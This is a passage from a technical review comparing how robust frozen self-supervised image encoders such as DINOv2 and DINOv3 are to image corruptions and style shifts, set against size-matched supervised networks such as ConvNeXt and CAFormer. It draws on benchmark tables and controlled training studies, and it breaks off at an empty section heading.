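| CAFormer-B36, 384 pixels | 99M | ImageNet-21k | 30.8 | leaderboard |
| *200 to 350 million* | | | | |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, frozen | 300M | 142M unlabelled | 31.5 | original paper |
| ConvNeXt-L, 384 pixels | 198M | ImageNet-21k | 40.2 | original paper |
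| ConvNeXt-XL | 350M | ImageNet-21k | 38.8 | leaderboard |
| VOLO-D5, adversarial training | 296M | ImageNet-1k | 38.4 | leaderboard |
| *Over 600 million* | | | | |
| DINOv2 ViT-g, frozen | 1.1B | 142M unlabelled | 28.2 | original paper |
| MAE ViT-H, fine-tuned | 632M | ImageNet-1k | 33.8 | leaderboard |
| MAE ViT-H, adversarial training | 632M | ImageNet-1k | 31.4 | leaderboard |

The leaderboard scores come from OpenCodePapers, a website that ranks published results, and are less certain than the others. A second leaderboard, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, lists the same scores with the same model names, and even the same bracketed note that ConvNeXt-XL's training augmentations overlap with the test corruptions. The two sites probably copied a common source, so their agreement is not an independent check. However, their DINOv2 entries match the DINOv2 paper.

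At 75 to 100 million parameters, the networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone have mCEs from 41.4 to 46.8, and DINOv2's ViT-B falls within that range at 42.7. CAFormer-B36 is the closest match, with an mCE of 42.6. Yu and colleagues report 85.5% clean accuracy for CAFormer without extra data or distillation, one point above DINOv2's ViT-B. CAFormer was therefore as robust to corruption as DINOv2's ViT-B, although it was trained on about 1.3 million photographs and DINOv2 on a hundred times as many.

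Pretraining on ImageNet-21k puts all five supervised designs except ConvNeXt-B ahead of DINOv2's ViT-B, by 4 to 12 points of mCE. CAFormer gains the most, and its mCE of 31.8 nearly matches the 31.5 of DINOv2's ViT-L, which has three times as many parameters.

DINOv2's ViT-L is about 7 points better than the best supervised network near its size. That lead is less certain than it looks, because CAFormer, the strongest supervised design in the table, has no entry at that size. The largest CAFormer that Yu and colleagues built is B36, so we don't know how a 300-million-parameter version would score.

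The comparison depends heavily on the choice of supervised network, and a plain ResNet-50 is a weak baseline for judging a frozen encoder in 2026. Training with PRIME and DeepAugment lowers ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 51.3 without adding parameters, which is better than DINOv2's ViT-S. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) evaluated 55 models and found that larger models in a family were usually more robust, and that transformers beat most convolutional networks but not ConvNeXt. Among normally trained networks, including transformers, ConvNeXt-L had the best average on the study's natural robustness tests.

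Leaderboards also favour the supervised side somewhat, because they collect the best results from many research groups, some of which, unlike Oquab and colleagues, developed their methods with ImageNet-C in mind. But this objection doesn't apply to ConvNeXt, whose results come from ordinary classifiers without special modules or further fine-tuning, and CAFormer was also a general-purpose design.

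The MAE rows are a reason not to attribute robustness to freezing itself. The same kind of encoder, a ViT-H pretrained with MAE on ImageNet-1k images, has an mCE of 61.4 when frozen and 33.8 after fine-tuning.

### Other shifts give a different ranking

The ConvNeXt paper also reports scores on the common test sets for other kinds of robustness. The last column below shows an estimate of how many points corruption adds to each network's error, based on the rough conversion from mCE to error rate.

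| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE | Error added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S, 21M | 81.1 | 33.5 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 54.4 | 24 |
| ConvNeXt-T, 29M, ImageNet-1k | 82.1 | 24.2 | 47.2 | 33.8 | 53.2 | 24 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, 86M | 84.5 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 50.6 | 42.7 | 18 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 89M, ImageNet-1k | 83.8 | 36.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 46.8 | 21 |
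| ConvNeXt-B, 89M, ImageNet-21k | 86.8 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 21 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, 300M | 86.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 59.3 | 31.5 | 11 |
| ConvNeXt-L, 198M, ImageNet-21k | 87.5 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 19 |

At the smallest size, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-T perform almost equally well on clean and corrupted photographs, but DINOv2 is 6 to 9 points better on the other three sets. A researcher who tested only on ImageNet-C would therefore miss the frozen encoder's clear advantage on sketches.

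ConvNeXt-B trained on ImageNet-1k has about as many parameters as DINOv2's ViT-B and similar clean accuracy, but DINOv2 scores 12 points higher on renditions and on sketches, and 18 points higher on ImageNet-A. When ConvNeXt-B is pretrained on ImageNet-21k and tested at 384 pixels, it beats DINOv2 by 7 points on ImageNet-A and by 1 to 2 points on renditions and sketches, with almost equal mCE. So the gap at this size depends on the supervised network's training data, and perhaps on image size.

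Among the large networks, DINOv2 does better than ConvNeXt on every shift, although ConvNeXt-L is 1.2 points more accurate on clean photographs. Parameter count doesn't explain all of DINOv2's lead, since ConvNeXt-XL, with 350 million parameters, still trails DINOv2's ViT-L by 2 points on ImageNet-A, 6 on renditions and 4 on sketches. The change with size is sharpest in the last column, where corruption does much less damage to larger DINOv2 networks but only slightly less to larger ConvNeXt networks. One possible reason is that a small student can't learn all of its teacher's resistance to corruption, but the DINOv2 paper doesn't test this.

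### What "similar size" can mean

Parameter count determines how much memory a network's weights take up, but it is a poor guide to how much computation the network does per image, because a vision transformer does more computation when it has more patches to process. According to *CanViT*, DINOv3's ViT-B needs 12 billion operations for an image 128 pixels wide and 215 billion at 512 pixels, with the same 86 million parameters. Smaller patches also increase the computation. DINOv2 cuts a 224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 pixels, while a transformer with the more usual 16-pixel patches would have 196.

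At 256 pixels, ViT-B needs only about 17% more operations than ConvNeXt-B when both are counted the same way. Siméoni and colleagues list 47 billion operations for ViT-B and 20 billion for ConvNeXt-B, but these figures are not directly comparable because some papers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others as two. *CanViT* gets the same 47 billion for ViT-B by counting each multiply-add as two. The ConvNeXt-B figure matches the one in the ConvNeXt paper, scaled up for the larger image, and that paper counts each multiply-add as one.

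DINOv2's ViT-B needs about 24 billion multiply-adds for a 224-pixel image, counting each multiply-add as one operation. ConvNeXt-B needs 15.4 billion at 224 pixels and 45.1 billion at 384, so neither of its rows in the table above matches DINOv2 in compute. The 224-pixel model, which does worse than DINOv2, uses about two thirds as much compute, and the 384-pixel model, which equals or beats it, uses nearly twice as much. Raising CAFormer's image size from 224 to 384 pixels improved mCE by only 1 point, so image size probably isn't the main reason for the gains from ImageNet-21k, at least on corrupted images.

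A comparison could instead match the amount of pretraining data, but counting images is also misleading, because the choice of images can matter far more than their number. DINOv2's 142 million images include the ImageNet-21k images, without their labels, and nine times as many others. When Oquab and colleagues trained a ViT-g on 142 million randomly sampled web images, it scored 59.4% on ImageNet-A. It scored 73.5% when trained on only the 14 million ImageNet-21k images, and 73.9% when trained on DINOv2's selected 142 million.

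Self-supervised and supervised networks of similar size differ most in total training compute. Oquab and colleagues estimate that reproducing their ViT-g takes 22,016 GPU-hours. They trained it for 625,000 steps on batches of 3,072 images, or 1.9 billion images with repeats. Their ViT-B then processed another 1.3 billion images, equivalent to a thousand passes over ImageNet-1k, while the ViT-g ran alongside it to supply the training targets.

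Someone choosing between two downloadable encoders can reasonably ignore the extra pretraining behind the self-supervised one, because they don't have to run it. But the extra pretraining matters when the question is whether self-supervised learning produces more robust features than labels do, because the supervised network might also have improved with a thousand more passes or a hundred times the images.

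Frozen encoders compare best with supervised networks on the number of trainable parameters. A probe on the class token of DINOv2's ViT-B has about 769,000 weights, less than 1% of the number trained in CAFormer-B36. This helps someone who needs many classifiers, since they can all use the output of one pass through the encoder. For a single classifier on a phone, however, frozen weights take up as much memory as trained ones.

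*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) pairs five ConvNeXt networks with Swin transformers that have nearly the same number of parameters and ImageNet accuracy, then tests both on synthetic images that vary one property of a scene at a time. Every ConvNeXt had higher average accuracy on these images than its paired Swin, even when the Swin was more accurate on ImageNet. Both networks in each pair learned from labels, so architecture alone can produce a difference in robustness. Comparing a frozen self-supervised vision transformer with a single supervised ConvNeXt therefore can't separate the effect of self-supervised learning from that of architecture.

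### The larger teacher behind a small encoder

To train DINOv2's smaller models, Oquab and colleagues adapted the student-teacher method described earlier. The finished ViT-g, with its weights frozen, replaces the slowly updated teacher. No patches are hidden from the student, and the released model is a running average of the student's weights.

To measure what this adds, they also trained a ViT-L from scratch. The last column below is their average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

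| DINOv2 encoder | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, trained from scratch | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| ViT-L, distilled from ViT-g | 86.3 | 74.5 |
| ViT-g, the teacher | 86.5 | 77.0 |

Distillation closes nearly all of the gap to the teacher on clean photographs and two thirds of it on the shifted sets. The distilled model also beats the other ViT-L on all 12 benchmarks. The two models differ in some smaller ways, including batch size and the design of one type of layer, so the teacher may not account for all of the gain.

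These averages are higher than in DINOv2's main robustness table, where the distilled ViT-L's scores on the same three sets average 68.3%. The tests must have differed somewhat, but the 5-point gain still indicates roughly how much distillation helps. On those three sets, DINOv2's ViT-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 6.7 points on average. If distillation contributes about 5 points there too, a ViT-L trained from scratch would have only a small lead, and ConvNeXt-L has a third fewer parameters. Oquab and colleagues give no ImageNet-C score for the ViT-L trained from scratch, so a similar estimate isn't possible for corruption.

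The small model runs without its teacher, so the size-matched table can reasonably leave out the teacher's parameters when the aim is to choose a model for practical use. By that measure, a distilled encoder is a good choice. But a comparison of training methods should give both sides a teacher or neither, because a supervised network can have a teacher too, and the CAFormer result came without one.

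DINOv3 depends on distillation even more heavily. Every smaller model is distilled from its 7B model, including a ViT-S with about 1/320 of the parameters. Siméoni and colleagues also distilled the 7B model into ConvNeXts and compared them with ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet-21k labels, which holds the architecture constant. At 256 pixels, the distilled ConvNeXt-B scores slightly lower than the supervised one on ImageNet-ReaL (88.5% against 89.3%), but 2.6 points higher on ObjectNet and 19.9 points higher on ImageNet-R (77.2% against 57.3%).

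The supervised scores in that comparison are lower than they could be. The ConvNeXt paper reports 64.9% on ImageNet-R with 384-pixel images for a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The distilled network's lead falls from about 20 points to 12 against that score, and from 23 to 15 for ConvNeXt-L. These leads are still large, and the networks compared have the same architecture and number of parameters. This is the best evidence in the DINO papers that a frozen encoder can handle changes of style better than a supervised network of the same size. It doesn't show that self-supervised learning would have produced such an encoder without a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

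The table for these ConvNeXts also contains a likely error. DINOv3's tiny and small versions have identical ImageNet-R and ObjectNet scores, so one version's scores were probably copied from the other's. The scores for the base and large versions are safer to cite.

### Supervised encoders trained on JFT

DINOv3's main robustness table includes three supervised encoders. Google researchers trained these very large vision transformers on JFT, a private collection of 3 to 4 billion labelled images. The largest, ViT-22B, has 22 billion parameters, about three times as many as DINOv3.

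| Frozen encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G, JFT labels | 89.0 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 78.8 | 69.6 |
| ViT-e, JFT labels | 89.3 | 82.5 | 94.3 | 81.6 | 71.5 |
| ViT-22B, JFT labels | 89.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 74.3 |
| DINOv3 7B, no labels | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 79.0 |

ViT-22B leads DINOv3 by 3.2 points on renditions but trails it by 3.1 points on ImageNet-A and 4.7 on ObjectNet. Siméoni and colleagues warn that the supervised scores are not directly comparable with their own, because they took them from the ViT-22B paper, which used a slightly different evaluation protocol.

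That warning deserves more weight than "slightly" suggests, because DINOv2's ViT-g scored 5.8 points higher on ImageNet-A under the DINOv3 protocol than in its own paper. That difference is larger than any of the three gaps between DINOv3 and ViT-22B. ViT-22B was evaluated under a third protocol, so the size and direction of the effect are unknown, but gaps of 3 to 5 points are too small to show which encoder is more robust.

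The JFT networks in these rows are supervised encoders with linear probes on top, and ImageNet labels never changed the encoders' weights. Comparing against them therefore tests whether labels help during pretraining, while the CAFormer and ConvNeXt scores show what happens when a network trains end to end on the task. The JFT networks have no scores for ImageNet-C or ImageNet-Sketch, so they provide no evidence about corruption.

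### Probes for the smaller DINOv3 models

Meta's own probe for DINOv3 covers only the 7B model, so adding the smaller encoders to the size-matched table requires finding or training a probe for them first. For these encoders, Siméoni and colleagues report accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL but not on the ordinary ImageNet labels.

*CanViT* supplies the missing probes and accuracies for 512-pixel images: 81.4% for ViT-S, 82.9% for ViT-S+, 85.0% for ViT-B, 87.4% for ViT-L and 87.7% for ViT-H+. Each encoder processed the training photographs eight or ten times with different random crops, and the class tokens were stored so that many probes could be trained without running the encoder again. An automated search chose the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and other settings for the probes.

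The search produced different recipes for different encoders, including one loss function for the three smallest and another for the two largest. Two groups that download the same DINOv3 encoder and train their own probes could therefore get different classifiers and robustness scores. The search also selected settings by their accuracy on the ImageNet validation photographs with the ReaL labels, so the reported accuracies may be slightly high.

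With these probes, DINOv3's ViT-B comes within half a point of CAFormer-B36's accuracy on clean photographs. It has 86 million parameters to CAFormer-B36's 99 million, but it uses much larger images. The mean corruption error (mCE) of DINOv3's ViT-B would be a useful addition to the table. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million test images, so computing the mCE would take about as many passes through the encoder as going through the ImageNet training set three times.

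### Requirements for a fair comparison

A comparison of a frozen encoder with a supervised network should match the following, or at least report them for both sides:

- total parameters and trainable parameters, as separate numbers
- image size, patch size and operations per image, with the counting convention
- the images and labels used at every stage of training, including those used to train a teacher
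- the size of any teacher, with a score for the same network trained without it
- training augmentations, especially any that resemble the test corruptions
- how the researchers trained the probe or fine-tuned the network, which data they used to choose the settings, and how much scores vary between runs
- clean accuracy, a separate score for each kind of shift, and the error under each corruption as well as the mCE

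## Training experiments that hold data and architecture fixed

Few pairs of downloadable encoders allow a fair comparison, because their developers chose different images, architectures and training lengths. Researchers can make fairer comparisons by training the networks themselves and changing only the objective or only the data. In these experiments, self-supervised features are often more robust than supervised ones, but not under every shift, and a better supervised training recipe or more labelled images can cancel the advantage. The pretraining images can affect robustness as much as the objective does.

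The broadest comparisons of training objectives date from 2022, before DINOv2, and use self-supervised methods such as SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. Like DINOv2, these methods train an encoder to produce similar features for two altered views of the same photograph.

### Separating the features from the head

A linear probe can fail on shifted images because the encoder lacks useful features, or because the probe relies on the wrong ones. Shi, Torr and colleagues separated these causes in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022). They trained eight algorithms on the same images: three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL), four autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing the image, and one supervised classifier. They then froze each encoder $f$ and fitted two linear heads to it, $c_i$ on labelled images like those used to train the encoder and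 $c_o$ on labelled shifted images.

Write $\text{acc}_i$ for accuracy on in-distribution test images and $\text{acc}_o$ for accuracy on shifted ones. The linear head bias is the accuracy gained on shifted images by refitting the head:

$$b = \text{acc}_o(f, c_o) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_i)$$

Shift sensitivity is the drop that remains after refitting:

$$s = \text{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_o)$$

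The two add up to $\text{acc}_i(f, c_i) - \text{acc}_o(f, c_i)$, the whole drop measured with an ordinary probe. The robustness tables for DINOv2 and DINOv3 all use a head like $c_i$, so their scores reflect weaknesses in both the head and the features.

The clearest example uses MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In the training images, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a plane, so either half is enough to predict the label. In the shifted images the pairing is random, and the classifier has to recognise the photograph. There are two classes, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

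| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted, ordinary head | Shifted, refitted head | Head bias | Shift sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised (average of 3) | 99.8 | 51.3 | 86.1 | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoder (average of 4) | 99.9 | 50.6 | 79.9 | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| Supervised | 99.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 | 47.6 |

With the ordinary head, all three approaches score about 51%, so they appear equally fragile. Refitting the head raises the self-supervised score to 86.1% but leaves the supervised score at 51.5%. The self-supervised features therefore contained information about the photograph that the ordinary head did not use, while the supervised features contained almost none that a linear head could use.

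The architectures in this test differed in width because the hyperparameter search also chose the number of base channels. The supervised network had 16, while the self-supervised ones had 32 to 128. Width doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because the plain autoencoder also had 16 and still reached 81.1% with a refitted head.

A second artificial dataset, CdSprites, has coloured shapes. When colour perfectly predicts shape in the training images, self-supervised encoders with a refitted head identify an average of 82.7% of shapes in the shifted images, compared with 44.0% for the supervised encoder. With the ordinary head, both again fall to chance, which is 33.3% for three shapes. But when colour predicts shape only some of the time, the supervised encoder does as well as the self-supervised ones. Its disadvantage in this experiment therefore depends on a perfect shortcut in the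 training data, which few real datasets have.

Refitting also requires labelled examples from the shifted domain. The refitted score therefore shows how well an encoder could work for someone with a few labelled sketches, and doesn't measure domain generalisation. Someone with only labelled photographs would still have the ordinary head and its bias.

### Hospitals and satellite images

Shi and colleagues ran the same test on two real datasets. Camelyon17 has tissue scans from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in scans from a hospital absent from training. FMoW has satellite images from different regions of the world, and the task is to name the type of building or land use. Accuracy on FMoW is for the region with the lowest accuracy. All the encoders were DenseNet-121 networks.

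The researchers also made harder versions by choosing training images so that the hospital or region perfectly predicted the label. These are the "forced shortcut" versions in the table.

| Dataset | Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted, ordinary head | Shifted, refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Self-supervised | 91.4 | 81.0 | 89.8 |
| Camelyon17 | Supervised | 90.3 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
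| Camelyon17, forced shortcut | Self-supervised | 87.2 | 76.8 | 80.9 |
| Camelyon17, forced shortcut | Supervised | 84.1 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| FMoW | Self-supervised | 38.7 | 22.3 | 29.6 |
| FMoW | Supervised | 73.3 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| FMoW, forced shortcut | Self-supervised | 36.2 | 19.7 | 26.9 |
| FMoW, forced shortcut | Supervised | 38.0 | 20.4 | 25.7 |

On ordinary Camelyon17, the self-supervised networks lead the supervised one by an average of 3 points after refitting, and results vary by one or two points between training runs. The choice of self-supervised method makes a larger difference, since SimCLR scores 92.7% and SimSiam scores 86.7%, about the same as the supervised network. With the forced shortcut, the average lead grows to 7.5 points, but the individual methods still range from 74.8% to 85.8%.

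On FMoW the supervised network is better by 6 points with either head, but its shift sensitivity is four times as high (37.7 against 9.1) because its in-distribution accuracy is much higher. Low sensitivity is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers, since the autoencoders have the lowest sensitivity on FMoW, 5.0, and also the lowest accuracy on the shifted images. Shi and colleagues treat low sensitivity as a safety advantage because in-distribution accuracy then predicts how well a classifier will do elsewhere.

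The self-supervised encoders might have done better on FMoW with more training. All the methods trained for the same number of passes over the data, 60 on FMoW and 10 on Camelyon17, in batches of only 32 images. Fixing the training length removes one difference between the methods, but it may put the self-supervised ones at a disadvantage because they usually need longer training than supervised ones to reach the same accuracy.

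### Distorted test images and distorted training images

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) compared supervised learning with contrastive learning, a label the paper applies to most methods that match two views of an image, including DINO. The researchers measured robustness as the share of its original accuracy that a classifier loses:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}$$

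The distortions in these experiments are stranger than those in ImageNet-C. A pixel-level distortion makes the images much darker or brighter. Patch-level distortions cut each image into squares and shuffle either the squares or the pixels inside them, using the same random order for every image.

In one set of tests, the researchers froze encoders pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs and distorted the images of the new task. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled each test image by comparing its features with those of labelled examples. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the two supervised versions lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy on average over five datasets, while nine contrastive versions lost between 32.8% and 36.5%.

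The vision transformers in these tests show how misleading the measure can be. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

| Frozen vision transformer | Accuracy, original images | Average accuracy, distorted images | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 94.2 | 63.8 | 32.3% |
| DeiT, supervised | 95.4 | 71.5 | 25.0% |
| DINO | 96.7 | 76.5 | 20.9% |
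| MoCo-v3 | 96.2 | 74.1 | 22.9% |
| MAE | 77.1 | 61.6 | 20.0% |

MAE loses the smallest share of its accuracy but makes the most mistakes on the distorted images. DINO is the best of the five on both clean and distorted images. The two supervised networks differ by 7 points in share of accuracy lost, while DINO is only 4 points better than DeiT, so the supervised recipe matters more here than the choice between DINO and a good supervised network.

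The result reverses when the distortion affects the pretraining images. With shuffled or brightened CIFAR-10 images, supervised training lost 16.7% of its accuracy on average, MoCo-v2 lost 20.3% and DINO lost 25.2%. To get similar clean accuracy, the researchers had to train most of the contrastive methods for 200 passes and the supervised network for only 30. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo-v2 lost 28.0% and the supervised network 11.0%. (The paper's running text gives 6.65% for the supervised network, but the eight losses in its table average 11.0%.)

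The likely cause is how contrastive methods make their two views. Random crops of an ordinary photograph usually share some content and structure, but crops of a shuffled image don't keep the same layout. When the researchers cropped the images before shuffling them, MoCo's loss from shuffling large squares fell from 17.1% to 6.0%, close to the supervised network's 6.8%.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically, for linear models. They added random noise to the training images, in directions that carry no useful information, and used a parameter $\alpha$ to set how closely the augmentations imitate that noise. With enough labelled images, a supervised model can learn to ignore the noise at any value of $\alpha$, because the noise doesn't help predict the labels. A self-supervised model can learn which variation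 is irrelevant only from the augmentations, so if they resemble the noise too little, the noise remains in the features even with unlimited data.

The same researchers found this pattern in experiments on CIFAR-10, where fog in the training images damaged the features of VICReg, a self-supervised method, more than those of a supervised network. Adding light fog to VICReg's augmentations helped its features separate the classes again.

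These results concern corrupted training images, so they don't contradict DINOv2's good scores on ImageNet-C, which corrupts only the test images. They matter for training self-supervised encoders on noisy medical or industrial images. They also suggest that robustness to a distortion depends partly on whether the augmentations cover it.

Contrastive pretraining did better when the change affected the mix of training images than when it affected their pixels. In *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, MoCo-v2 lost 0.9% of its accuracy on average when CIFAR-10 was replaced with computer-generated copies, while the supervised network lost 7.7%. When some ImageNet classes had far more training images than others, MoCo-v2 lost 0.7% and the supervised network 3.2%, but the supervised network was still more accurate, at 44.9% against 32.1%.

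The paper also suggests that contrastive training gives better results on distorted test images because it keeps the features of images in a class more spread out, while supervised training pulls them together. Adding a small feature-spreading term to the supervised loss raised accuracy on images with shuffled squares from 39.7% to 44.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at 94.2%. DINOv2's KoLeo penalty also spreads features. When Oquab and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on ImageNet-A but only 0.5 on ImageNet. So part of the self-supervised advantage may come from spreading the features, which supervised training can also do.

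### Pretraining with and without labels before fine-tuning

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared seven pretrained encoders on five datasets in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*. Unlike the previous studies, theirs fine-tuned every encoder, so the results show which pretraining gives the best starting point for fine-tuning, not which frozen features are best.

The datasets include Camelyon17 and FMoW. Waterbirds shows land and water birds against backgrounds that usually match the bird, iWildCam has photographs from wildlife cameras, and DomainNet has the same objects in six visual styles. The scores below are for ordinary training with data augmentation. They are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and FMoW, macro F1 (an average over the species) for iWildCam, and accuracy for the others.

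| Encoder and pretraining | Waterbirds | FMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ResNet-50* | | | | | |
| MoCo, ImageNet-1k | 82.5 | 36.4 | 90.9 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Labels, ImageNet-1k | 80.7 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k | 82.9 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 | 49.8 |
| *ViT-B* | | | | | |
| MoCo, ImageNet-1k | 84.7 | 36.2 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| MAE, ImageNet-1k | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |
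| Labels, ImageNet-1k | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |

For ResNet-50, MoCo beats supervised pretraining on the same images in all five tests. For ViT-B, MoCo is 8 points better than supervised pretraining on Waterbirds, about equal on Camelyon17 and DomainNet, and 5 points worse on iWildCam. Supervised pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k matches or beats MoCo on every test for ResNet-50. For ViT-B, it does so on every test except DomainNet, where the two are practically equal.

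Liu and colleagues suggest that labels help when an image has one main object, as in iWildCam, and that MAE suits images filled with small details, such as tissue and satellite images. This fits their scores, but they didn't test the explanation separately. They recommend supervised pretraining on as much data as possible for recognising objects, and considering self-supervised pretraining when data is limited. DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, has since made that advice out of date for choosing which encoder to download. Their results still show that an advantage found on ImageNet-1k may disappear with more labelled data.

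*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025), a more recent test, gives similar reason for caution about training recipes. It used an image generator to add 14 kinds of shift, including snow, fog, cartoon style and tattoos, to pictures of ImageNet objects in gradually increasing amounts. It compared classifiers by relative corruption error, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100.

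With the same ViT-B architecture and only ImageNet-1k images, an ordinary supervised network scored 0.926 (lower is better), MAE 0.732, MoCo-v3 0.669 and the original DINO 0.636. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k scored 0.722. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than extra labelled data does. But they also tested DeiT3, a ViT-B with a newer supervised recipe, which scored 0.610 without extra images, slightly better than DINO. The result therefore depends on which supervised recipe is used in the comparison.

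The self-supervised networks in this comparison were fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, so the scores support self-supervision as a first stage of training but don't show how its frozen features would have done. Rankings also sometimes changed with the strength of the shift. Under the painting-style shift, the ordinary supervised ViT did better than the other architectures at low strength and worse at high strength.

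### Captions on the same images

In the published tables, CLIP-style encoders outperform DINOv2 on changes of style, but they were also trained on different images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that difference in *Data or Language Supervision* by training two ViT-B models on the same 10 million web images for 20 epochs each. They trained one with CLIP, which also used the images' captions, and the other with the original DINO method, which used only the images.

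| Linear probe accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8 | 53.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 74.7 |
| DINO | 66.4 | 53.5 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 54.1 |

ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 are new samples of images similar to those in ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Both encoders lose about 13 points on ImageNet-V2, and DINO loses less than the other encoder on CIFAR-10.1. Captions made a large difference only in distinguishing similar things, such as car models. The researchers conclude that the amount of data governs robustness. This goes further than their experiment, because they trained at only one data size.

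The experiments also didn't test corruptions, sketches or renditions, so they don't explain why CLIP-style encoders lead on ImageNet-R. The feature analysis gives a reason to expect some effect from captions, because CLIP tended to group pictures of the same kind of object across styles, while DINO was more sensitive to colour and style. Probing these two encoders on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C would be useful and take little compute.

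### Changing the images and keeping the method

Oquab and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping DINOv2's method fixed and changing the training images. This experiment produced the ImageNet-A scores given earlier for curated and uncurated images. They trained a ViT-g for the same number of steps on each of four datasets: ImageNet-21k, ImageNet-21k without the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes, DINOv2's curated collection, and an equally large random sample from the same web source as that collection. They trained every probe on labelled images as usual.

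| Pretraining images | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, 142M | 85.8 | 73.9 | 82.3 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-21k, 14M | 85.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet-21k without ImageNet-1k classes | 85.3 | 70.3 | 80.1 | 66.5 |
| Uncurated, 142M | 83.3 | 59.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 |

Training on the uncurated images lowers ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 14.5 points. All four encoders have the same architecture and objective, so this difference in robustness comes from the images alone. It is larger than most differences between objectives in the controlled studies.

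The row without ImageNet-1k classes helps to explain why. Removing those classes takes away only about 9% of the images, but it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points on ImageNet-A, which uses 200 of them, and by 0.6 points on ImageNet. Training on unlabelled photographs of the classes in a test therefore makes the features more robust on that test. Most of the performance remains without these images, so DINOv2's score doesn't depend mainly on having seen those exact classes in ImageNet photographs.

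The curated set has ten times as many images as ImageNet-21k, but the 0.4-point difference between them on ImageNet-A is within sampling error, so the larger set brought no clear gain at this model size and training length. However, Oquab and colleagues find that the larger set helps more on most other benchmarks as the network grows.

The encoder trained on uncurated images scores slightly higher than the ImageNet-21k one on Places205, which tests scene recognition, and has the best score of the four at labelling every pixel of a scene. Using uncurated images lowers scores most on tests that require recognising particular objects, animals and plants. Curation therefore seems to improve features for certain subjects more than it improves robustness in general.

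*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) criticizes DINOv2 and DINOv3 for using benchmark images to guide the selection of training images, and for repeating some benchmark training images up to 100 times. It warns that this could leave the encoders fragile on unfamiliar kinds of data. The DINOv2 ablation can't confirm or rule this out, because ImageNet-A is its only test of robustness. Testing the same four encoders on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and sketches would show whether curation also helps with noise and changes of style.

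*Self-Soupervision* (2026) adds a stage of self-supervised training before fine-tuning, then averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks. When that stage used the ordinary fine-tuning images, the method gained 0.9 points over other ways of averaging on both ImageNet-C and LAION-C, a newer corruption benchmark. When that stage used unlabelled images with the test corruptions, the gains were 3.5 and 7 points respectively. The training and test images were separate, but the network had already seen the types of corruption, so the larger gains show adaptation to a known shift.

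### DINOv2 trained on ImageNet-1k alone

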